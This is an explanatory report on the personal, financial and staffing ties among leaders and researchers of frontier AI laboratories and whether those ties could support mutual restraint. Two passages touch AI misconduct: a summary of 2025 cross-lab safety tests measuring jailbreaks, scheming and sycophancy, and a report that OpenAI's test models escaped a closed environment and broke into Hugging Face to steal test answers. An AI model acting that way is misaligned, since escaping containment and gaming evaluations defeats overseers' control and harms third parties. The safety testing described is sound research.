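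These accounts are compatible, because a dispute about who runs a laboratory is also about safety if the people involved expect its leader to decide when a model is too dangerous. But it is hard to tell from these accounts how much of the split was about safety. Many of the details come from people close to the two companies who spoke after the companies had become bitter rivals, and Anthropic attracts customers and staff partly by presenting itself as the safer choice.

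### The laboratories that followed

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and founded Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Hoffman, who was still on OpenAI's board. Musk recruited xAI's founding team in 2023 largely from people who had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. He had helped dismiss Altman in November 2023, though the board reinstated Altman within days. The new company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which limited its releases but not the pace of its work. Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a group that included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since worked at Anthropic for a few months.

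### Kinds of personal tie

| Kind of tie | Example | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Same employer | Brockman and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, 2016 to 2020 | Amodei refused to go on working with Brockman |
| Teacher and student | Hinton supervised Sutskever's doctorate in Toronto | Both joined Google in 2013; Sutskever left for OpenAI |
| Co-authors | Hassabis and Sutskever on DeepMind's 2016 paper about AlphaGo, its Go-playing program | Sutskever was already at OpenAI when the paper appeared |
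| Marriage and shared housing | Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky, who lived with her brother | Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 |
| Effective altruist circles | Karnofsky's philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined the board | Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had founded Anthropic |
| Investment | Google's stake in Anthropic | Google still holds it |

The ties also overlap. While Dario Amodei was quarreling with Altman, his brother-in-law sat on the board that supervised Altman. In these examples, family and financial ties have lasted, while former colleagues have mostly become competitors.

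### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google's investment in Anthropic is the largest formal tie between two of the five main laboratories. The first deal, announced in February 2023, gave Google roughly 10 percent of Anthropic for $300 million (Mollman, 2023, *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*). By 2025 Google held 14 percent, according to court documents reported by Data Center Dynamics. An agreement limited its stake to 15 percent and gave it no voting rights, board seats or board observers.

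In April 2026 Google committed another $10 billion to Anthropic and offered $30 billion more if the company met performance targets (Bloomberg, *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic*, 2026). In June Fortune (2026) still put Google's stake at roughly 14 percent. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It had projected that Google would own 13.7 percent after the offering, assuming a price of $74 a share (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

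The stake gives Google almost no formal control because its shares generally carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a structure in which a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and a separate trust elects most of the directors. Google does have commercial leverage, because Anthropic reaches many customers through the online marketplaces of cloud companies, including Google. These marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

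Google's stake in Anthropic can both help and hinder restraint. If Google slowed down and its customers moved to Anthropic, Google would recover about a seventh of any resulting rise in Anthropic's value, so caution would cost it somewhat less. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google to offset its own losses if it slowed down. But Google also profits when Anthropic grows, and the conditional $30 billion may reward Anthropic for growing fast.

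### How dense is the network?

Network density is the share of all possible pairs in a group that are linked. In a group of n people with m linked pairs, it is 2m/(n(n−1)). Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sutskever, Hassabis and Suleyman form 15 possible pairs.

Two of the six leaders count as linked here if they were at the same laboratory at the same time. Altman, Musk and Sutskever were at OpenAI from its opening in December 2015. Amodei joined in mid-2016 and Musk left in February 2018, so all four overlapped for more than a year and a half, which makes six linked pairs. Hassabis and Suleyman, who worked together at DeepMind from 2010 to 2019, are the seventh. Seven of the 15 possible pairs are therefore linked, a density of 0.47. No chain of former colleagues within the six connects the four from OpenAI to the two from DeepMind.

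Now suppose that sharing a parent company also counts. Hassabis and Suleyman became part of Google in January 2014. Sutskever worked there until late 2015, and Amodei was there in early 2016, as a researcher in Google Brain, according to his introduction at the Council on Foreign Relations. That links each of those two with both Hassabis and Suleyman, which adds four pairs. With 11 pairs the density is 0.73, and the clusters join. Other rules give other answers:

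| What counts as a link | Linked pairs | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work in the same laboratory, which excludes Musk, a co-chair and donor | 4 | 0.27 |
| Any service in the same laboratory at the same time | 7 | 0.47 |
| The same, or a shared parent company | 11 | 0.73 |
| The same again, or an investment, which adds Musk's stake in DeepMind | 13 | 0.87 |
| Working in the same laboratory in June 2024 | 0 | 0 |

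The figure is zero because Sutskever left OpenAI, so all six are now at different companies. The higher figures also need some caution. Google Brain and DeepMind were separate laboratories until Google combined them into Google DeepMind in 2023, and Amodei's time at Google overlapped for less than a year with that of colleagues in London. The link between Sutskever and Hassabis is firmer because they also wrote a paper together.

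The density depends as much on the choice of people as on the rule. Adding Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who never worked in a laboratory with any of the six, raises the number of possible pairs to 28 and lowers the two densities from 0.47 to 0.25 and from 0.73 to 0.39. Density also counts a link between enemies the same as a link between friends, so a high figure is better evidence that people can reach one another than that they would keep a promise.

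### Disputes that ended in new competitors

OpenAI began as an attempt to keep Google from controlling AI. Anthropic was founded by a group at OpenAI who could not accept Altman's leadership or remove him. Musk failed to win control of OpenAI and eventually built xAI. Sutskever's new company fits this pattern of conflict less certainly, because he did not publicly attribute his departure to a dispute. Inflection and Thinking Machines fit it poorly, since neither began with a known quarrel over safety.

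In each of the first three cases, the founders' fear of AI made them less willing to leave it to somebody else. Musk and Altman distrusted Google, Sutskever and Brockman distrusted Musk, and Amodei distrusted Altman. Metz and colleagues note that the people who call themselves most worried about AI are among those most determined to build it, because they believe that only they can keep it safe. People who expect AI to transform the world also have more reason to fight over who controls it than they would if they expected an ordinary product.

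The founders could also leave their employers fairly easily. A leading AI researcher who disagreed with an employer could find investors and start a laboratory, whereas physicists who disagreed with Szilard about secrecy could publish a paper. Each new laboratory is another company that would have to consent to any agreement to restrain dangerous work. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI form six pairs, and a broken promise between any two could be enough to make the others speed up.

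This history probably makes common origins look worse than they are, because newspapers report quarrels that lead to new companies but usually not disagreements that colleagues settle among themselves. Shared origins have also held some groups together. The Amodeis and their five co-founders still jointly control Anthropic, almost six years after leaving OpenAI.

Loyalty within a laboratory does little for restraint between laboratories, though, and may harden a group against its former colleagues. Any pact that includes both OpenAI and Anthropic would require Amodei to rely on a promise from Altman. Amodei relied on one in 2018 and concluded that Altman had promised something different to Brockman and Sutskever.

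## Friendship and hostility among the leaders since 2022

The dealings of Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis since 2022 offer some evidence on whether knowing a rival leads to trusting him. The evidence comes partly from court exhibits and public statements, and partly from reporters' unnamed sources, many of whom are current or former employees of the companies.

### Altman and Amodei

In early 2022 Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, but did not release it, later saying it had wanted to do safety research first. OpenAI had similar projects, and some of its officials were considering a March 2023 launch of a chat assistant alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Four people familiar with the matter described this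 to Reuters, whose June 2026 report also ran in Daily Sabah.

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by suggesting that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry. The suggestion relies on accounts from four unnamed people. If they are right, Altman's order brought the launch forward by three or four months, since OpenAI was already considering a March launch.

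Anthropic was withholding a working model at the time, but its restraint achieved little. Altman had heard a rumor about the chatbot, but Reuters did not report that he knew Anthropic was holding it back. He could have asked Amodei, but he would have needed a reason to believe the answer. Anthropic launched Claude a few months later, although by then ChatGPT had removed much of the reason to wait. Anthropic has also imitated OpenAI. Around late 2024, according to three unnamed people, Amodei moved researchers onto models that reason step by step after seeing OpenAI succeed with them.

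When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it approached Amodei about replacing him as chief executive and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, as Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. A merger could have allowed one person to slow both laboratories. A former OpenAI executive said in a deposition that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly". Altman returned within days, but three people told Reuters that news of the proposal had infuriated many OpenAI employees.

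OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoided attacking each other by name in public until 2026. That February, when OpenAI was planning to sell advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic spent millions of dollars on Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertising in chatbots, with headlines such as "Deception" and "Betrayal". Altman replied that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", and that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, insisted on television that the commercials were not about OpenAI or any other company.

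Later that month, at a summit in New Delhi, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi had the technology executives on stage join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, touched elbows instead.

An awkward photograph is weak evidence of whether two people could keep an agreement. The Pentagon dispute that followed is better evidence, because it concerned limits one company wanted to keep. Anthropic objected to some military uses of its models, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. While it argued with the Pentagon, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to do classified work there. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued the administration.

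In a memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and described many of Altman's comments as "straight up lies". After the memo leaked, Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could expect from two such leaders. OpenAI had not promised to hold out alongside Anthropic, so signing with the Pentagon was not defection, but it gave the Pentagon less reason to accept Anthropic's limits. Amodei also connected the episode to his years at OpenAI, calling it "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman" in a passage that the Wall Street Journal quoted.

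The Journal's account of the feud, republished by To Vima, draws on current and former employees and people close to the leaders. It reports that Amodei told colleagues the court battle between Altman and Musk was like the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and that he compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. It also reports that he called Brockman's $25 million donation to a political committee supporting President Trump "evil". The Journal did not name its sources for these remarks, so they are less certain than the leaked memo, though they fit its tone.

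By the summer both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and they were also quarreling over Anthropic's reported revenue. According to two unnamed people, OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting overstated its revenue by billions of dollars. Reuters reviewed a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic counts everything its customers pay, including the part it later passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts what is left after paying Microsoft. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practices. Executives at each company pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, and some banks separated the teams working for the two clients to stop leaks.

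The joint call to slow down, made on 12 September, does not seem to have repaired the relationship between Altman and Amodei. On 29 September The Atlantic published an article by Kevin Roose, who had interviewed more than 150 people. According to 龙's summary, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, several unnamed people said the two men still despised each other.

### Musk and Altman

Musk and Altman had been closer. In February 2023, five years after Musk left OpenAI, Altman texted him "You're my hero" and thanked him for his help, but added that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologized for any hurt and wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake". *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes both messages from documents in Musk's lawsuit.

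In his lawsuit, Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose by building a for-profit company on it. He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the company. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain only a nonprofit, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not control the company himself.

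The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limit was three years (Fortune, 2026). The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had deceived Musk; the verdict form shows answers only about the deadline (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said the case was decided on "a calendar technicality" and that he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

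The exhibits are more useful here than the verdict because they record what the founders wrote when they did not expect outsiders to read it. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over control, Brockman wrote in his private journal that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". On 6 November, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that if they turned it into a type of for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also expected Musk's story to "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him.

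Musk posted part of the journal online in January 2026. Brockman replied that Musk had picked out lines dishonestly, that the founders and Musk had already agreed on a for-profit as the next step, and that the passages concerned whether to accept Musk's "draconian terms". Altman added that in a discussion about succession, Musk had talked about his children controlling AGI. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reproduces the exchange. The journal is strong evidence that Brockman doubted the assurance he had just helped to give, but weaker evidence that Musk was the innocent party, since by OpenAI's account he also wanted a for-profit, with himself in charge.

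Each man also thought he had misjudged the other. Altman testified that he had thought very highly of Musk, but that Musk had abandoned OpenAI and "didn't really care about the things I thought he cared about". Musk's case depended on his having believed what the others told him. A promise between friends was hard to enforce. Before the trial, Sam Brunson, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, told Roytburg that donors generally cannot sue a charity for changing course unless it lied to them when they gave. Brunson doubted that Musk had an explicit written guarantee.

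Shivon Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, had sat on OpenAI's board. Before the trial, Roytburg expected OpenAI's lawyers to argue that she had passed information about the company to Musk while she was a director. If she did, their relationship gave Musk inside information about a rival. A restraint network would need such information, but obtaining it this way would make the rival more guarded.

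Musk and Brockman could still reach each other directly. Two days before the trial, Musk contacted Brockman to ask about a settlement. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. Reuters' *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (2026) cites a court filing for this exchange. The jurors did not see it because the judge ruled settlement talks inadmissible, The Next Web reported.

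The trial may also have made private contact riskier for other leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that lawyers made public emails, diary entries and sometimes embarrassing text messages, and that texts between Altman and a former OpenAI executive became material for parody songs. Leaders who want to warn a competitor about a dangerous result now have to consider that someone may read the message aloud in court.

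Musk has two other cases against OpenAI. In one, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take them, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The other suit was against Apple and OpenAI. By 18 September, six days after the joint call, Musk's company had settled with Apple but was still suing OpenAI, which had tried and failed to see the settlement terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

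### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

Hassabis and Amodei get along much better in public. At their session in January 2026, Amodei said that the two of them could work things out if there were no Chinese competition. He also said that researchers led both Google and Anthropic, or at least the research side of each, and that he thought companies of that kind would succeed. Hassabis answered "Very much, yes", according to the transcript in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*. Hassabis called for international minimum safety standards for releasing AI and expected Amodei to agree. He thought the technical risks were manageable if the best minds had time to work on them together, but much harder to manage if separate projects were racing one another.

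On another panel that week, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined. He said, "I think so." Transformer compared the two leaders' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to slow down but neither will do it alone.

Hassabis's and Amodei's proposals differed somewhat, however. Hassabis's pause would need the consent of Chinese companies and the Chinese government. Amodei wanted to deny China advanced chips first, and a government that has just lost access to those chips may be less willing to join a pause. Amodei wished to slow down to Hassabis's timeline, but neither man said how he would check on the other.

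Alex Heath, who was in Davos that week, gave a less harmonious account in *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, published by Sources. He wrote that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had spent the week criticizing one another, though the examples are more one-sided than that. Hassabis told Heath it was interesting that OpenAI had turned to advertisements so early, and that "maybe they feel they need to make more revenue". The next day Amodei said that no "death race" with another large company was forcing Anthropic to make money from a billion free users.

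Altman was not there for either remark. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, replied that Hassabis worked for the world's biggest online advertising platform, and called Amodei's comments "elitist" and "undemocratic". Hassabis and Amodei do not attack each other in Heath's report, and Heath came away thinking the industry had decided to gang up on OpenAI.

The goodwill between Hassabis and Amodei is real, at least on stage, but some of it may come from having OpenAI as a common opponent. Amodei's compliment to companies led by researchers was also a criticism of OpenAI. The moderator joked that she would not ask what would happen to the other companies, because Amodei would not answer. A pact that grew out of this friendship would have to include OpenAI, which both men had spent the week criticizing.

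Hassabis and Amodei have been friendly, but neither has yet had to keep a promise that would hurt his company. Google competes with Anthropic for business customers, but it also owns a stake in Anthropic, so it profits when Anthropic does well. Since the Davos meeting, Hassabis has given up daily control of Gemini. By early March, Anthropic had revised its safety policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model merely because it did not yet know how to make the model safe. That is consistent with what Amodei said at Davos about slowing down alone, but it made restraint depend more on an agreement that nobody had made.

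### Whether knowing a rival helps

Someone who has worked with a rival can compare his promises with his past conduct. Amodei was unusually well placed to judge Altman's. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safer AGI project emerged, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. During the negotiations over Microsoft's $1 billion investment, Amodei wanted to make sure that Microsoft could not block a future takeover of OpenAI, which was the likeliest way to carry out that promise. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree. According to 龙, Amodei counted this among the times he thought Altman had misled him. Someone who had only read the charter would not have known that the promise might be hard to keep.

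Sutskever came to a similar view of Altman. One of his memos to OpenAI's board began with a list of Altman's supposed habits, and the first item was "Lying". Amodei wrote in private notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Tech Brew took both quotations from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the documents as a collection of "alleged deceptions and manipulations". The conclusion carries some weight because two senior colleagues reached it, although both now run companies that compete with Altman's.

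People who doubt each other's word can still make a deal, and their doubt may lead them to set more careful terms. In November 2019 Altman told OpenAI's board by email that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The truce lasted a few months. When Amodei's group left a year later, the two sides discussed how many employees it could take, how long each would avoid hiring the other's staff, and whether they could speak badly of each other in public, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another summary of Roose's article. Even if they agreed not to, they have since spoken badly of each other in public.

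Musk's experience counts against the idea that familiarity makes promises easy to judge. He had worked with Altman and Brockman for about two years when they gave him the assurance of November 2017, and he says he believed it. If OpenAI's account is right, Altman and Brockman misread a close partner. Years of contact had not shown either side what the other would do once control of the company was at stake.

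The evidence better supports the idea that knowing a rival gives a leader reasons to distrust him. Amodei interpreted the Pentagon deal through old grievances that a competitor with no shared history would not have had. But ordinary competition also explains some of the hostility. Lehane and Hassabis traded insults though they had never fallen out as colleagues, and Reuters compared Altman and Amodei with Bill Gates and Steve Jobs, who quarreled over whether Microsoft had copied Apple.

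| Pair | Relationship | What knowing each other seems to have done | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei | Hostile | Gave Amodei reasons for distrust, and a way to judge Altman's promises | Public remarks and a leaked memo; unnamed people for the ChatGPT launch and for their contempt in September 2026 |
| Musk and Altman | Hostile, once close | Gave both reasons for distrust without helping either to judge the other | Texts, testimony and Brockman's journal |
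| Sutskever and Altman | Broken off in 2023 | Gave Sutskever reasons for distrust | Sutskever's memo, quoted by The New Yorker |
| Hassabis and Amodei | Friendly | Gave Amodei confidence, which no costly promise has tested | Public transcripts |
| Hassabis and Altman | Cool | Little sign of an effect either way | Hassabis's remarks at Davos; unnamed rivals who told Heath that Altman's pursuit of computing capacity annoyed them |

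The two leaders in the friendliest of these five pairs never worked in the same laboratory. Five pairs are too few to show that leaders get along better when they haven't worked together, and Google's investment in Anthropic would encourage good relations anyway.

Hostile leaders still make narrow agreements with each other. Goldman noted during the Pentagon dispute that OpenAI and Anthropic had at times tested the safety of each other's models. In May 2026, when Anthropic was growing faster than its supply of computers, it was renting Musk's data center, according to Fortune. Anthropic can easily tell whether the computers it has paid for are running, but Amodei would find it much harder to tell whether Altman had slowed the training of OpenAI's next model.

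## Researchers and recruits who link the laboratories

Altman and Amodei may despise each other, but many people who used to work for one of them now work for the other. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, has worked for both. Researchers who have moved between laboratories could help restrain dangerous work even if their chief executives never spoke to each other. They take news and habits with them when they change employers, and they sometimes work on safety with people at rival companies. They are also hard to replace, so a threat to quit or speak out may change a company's decision.

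### Who moves where

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to measure how many recruits stay at each company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
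|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

A fast-growing company makes many hires per departure even when many people leave. If its staff grows by a share g in a year and it hires r people for each one who leaves, departures equal g/(r − 1) of its initial staff. Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 152 percent for Anthropic and 97 percent for OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 percent of its initial research and engineering staff and OpenAI about 21 percent, a smaller gap than the one between their ratios of hires to departures.

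In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 60 percent went to three direct competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left within a day of each other, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic.

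So much movement between laboratories would make it harder to break a pact in secret. If DeepMind promised to slow down and did not, someone who had seen the work might be at Anthropic a few months later. Confidentiality terms would forbid a full account, but a general remark would be hard to prevent. But SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic therefore learns more about its rivals than they learn about Anthropic, and few people leave it and take its habits elsewhere.

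Researchers who can move easily may also leave a laboratory that withholds research. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a stricter review of papers and a six-month embargo on some generative AI research, to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with the tighter rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive. A laboratory that held back papers because they were dangerous, rather than for commercial reasons, could lose the same kind of people.

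### Recruits who explain their choice

Amodei (2026) thinks recruitment can improve a rival's conduct, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

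If it works, it suits companies whose leaders dislike each other. Altman would only have to want the researchers Amodei was hiring, without trusting Amodei or promising him anything. But Amodei does not name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one, and he gives no figures. He also has a strong interest in the claim, because it helps justify building frontier models at a company founded out of concern about them.

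The staffing figures support his claim that Anthropic attracts people its rivals would like to keep, but they do not show that safety attracts them. SignalFire credited Anthropic's success to the autonomy it gives researchers, its flexible working arrangements and Claude's popularity among developers. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Better evidence would be a practice that a rival adopted soon after losing candidates over it, when customers and lawmakers were not asking for it.

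The same pressure can work against caution. A recruit who tells DeepMind that OpenAI offered more computing power, or was further ahead, gives DeepMind a reason to speed up. Amodei concedes that his method works best for the leading company, but that a company that stays in the lead also accelerates the field.

### The joint safety tests of 2025

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. Both Claude models followed a developer's rules very well when a user tried to override them, slightly better than OpenAI's o3, but they were easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their trained safeguards, than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70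 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more false statements. In tests for scheming, or deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

Anthropic tested, among other things, whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, report wrongdoing or cooperate with people trying to misuse them. OpenAI acknowledged that the results showed room for improvement in several areas. But Anthropic also found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than a Claude model, VentureBeat reported. Each company published some results that made its competitor look better, which is modest evidence of good faith. The comparisons are rough because each company had developed its tests on its own models.

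Anthropic said it compared notes with OpenAI because no single team could think of every useful test. In an interview for *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued that such cooperation was becoming more important. The companies still quarreled. *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its models over alleged misuse.

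The tests required little of either company. Neither had to delay a product or reveal what it was training next. All the models were already public, and OpenAI accessed Claude through the same interface that paying customers use, though each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers. The tests show that safety researchers can cooperate while their employers compete, as long as both employers allow it.

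### The revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's employees overruled their board in November 2023. After the directors dismissed Altman on a Friday, staff circulated a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. About 500 people had signed it at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers included Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman.

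Altman was back five days after his dismissal. The staff's threat to leave was credible partly because they had little to lose by leaving. Their letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, said Microsoft had assured them that it had positions for everyone. They also made a single demand, which the directors could meet within days.

The revolt favored Altman, the chief executive, over the board whose job was to supervise him. It was not a demand for faster development, since the board had accused him of a lack of candor, not recklessness. But a future board that wanted to stop a project against the chief executive's wishes would have to consider that the staff might leave too.

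A threat to quit unless a laboratory slowed down would probably be weaker, because most of those who left would get their best offers from other frontier laboratories, where their work would speed up a competitor. The threat might still succeed if the competitor were clearly more cautious, or if employees of several laboratories made it together.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of rival companies have begun to make joint demands. In early 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which supported Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter did not stop OpenAI from doing classified work for the Pentagon.

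A broader statement, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

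A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 533 of them from Anthropic. By early August there were 1,324, as Willison (2026) noted. The senior signers included:

- Anthropic: Amodei and four other co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah
- OpenAI: Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, and Mark Chen, chief research officer
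- Google DeepMind: Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on safety and alignment
- Meta: Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist
- Thinking Machines Lab: Schulman
- Safe Superintelligence: Sutskever, who was not on the list on the first day

Altman, Hassabis and Musk were not on the first day's list either. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called SpaceXAI the one conspicuous absence among the companies, and reproduced a count by Andrew Trask that compares the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

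| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares probably understate support among the people who build the models, because the totals seem to include sales and office staff. Even so, roughly 4 percent of employees signed the 2026 request to the US government, and none of them threatened to do anything if it refused. In 2023, 97 percent of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit.

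The signers also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools themselves before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, wanted a coordinated slowdown. Because of these differences, the short request they all signed could specify little about who should slow down or when.

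It is also unclear how much pressure the statement put on the employers, since Amodei signed it himself and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop", a remark quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers answered that any company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. That fairly answers a demand for a complete stop, but it does not excuse a company from smaller sacrifices that it could bear alone.

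The statement's main achievement may have been to create what Schulman called common knowledge. Many researchers had probably worried privately about the speed of AI. The statement let a researcher at OpenAI see hundreds of names from Anthropic and Google, and know that the people there could see OpenAI's names too. A chief executive who proposed a slowdown would have less reason to fear that rivals' staff would dismiss the idea. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by 19 August OpenAI had paused some work and both it and Anthropic were slowing some releases, but neither had stopped. The statement deserves little credit for OpenAI's pause, because Altman attributed a halt in training to the Hugging Face breach. Four rival leaders did adopt the statement's word "pacing" in September.

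### Shares, silence and ambition

Many of the employees who could press a laboratory to slow down own shares in it. Brockman has about $30 billion worth of OpenAI shares and Sutskever about $7 billion, according to testimony from the Musk trial reported in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Most employees own far less, but they too would lose money if their company slowed down and its rivals did not. A slowdown by every laboratory would threaten their shares less, so employees who own shares can support it more easily. Now that Anthropic is a public company, its employees may become freer to criticize it or leave as they sell their shares.

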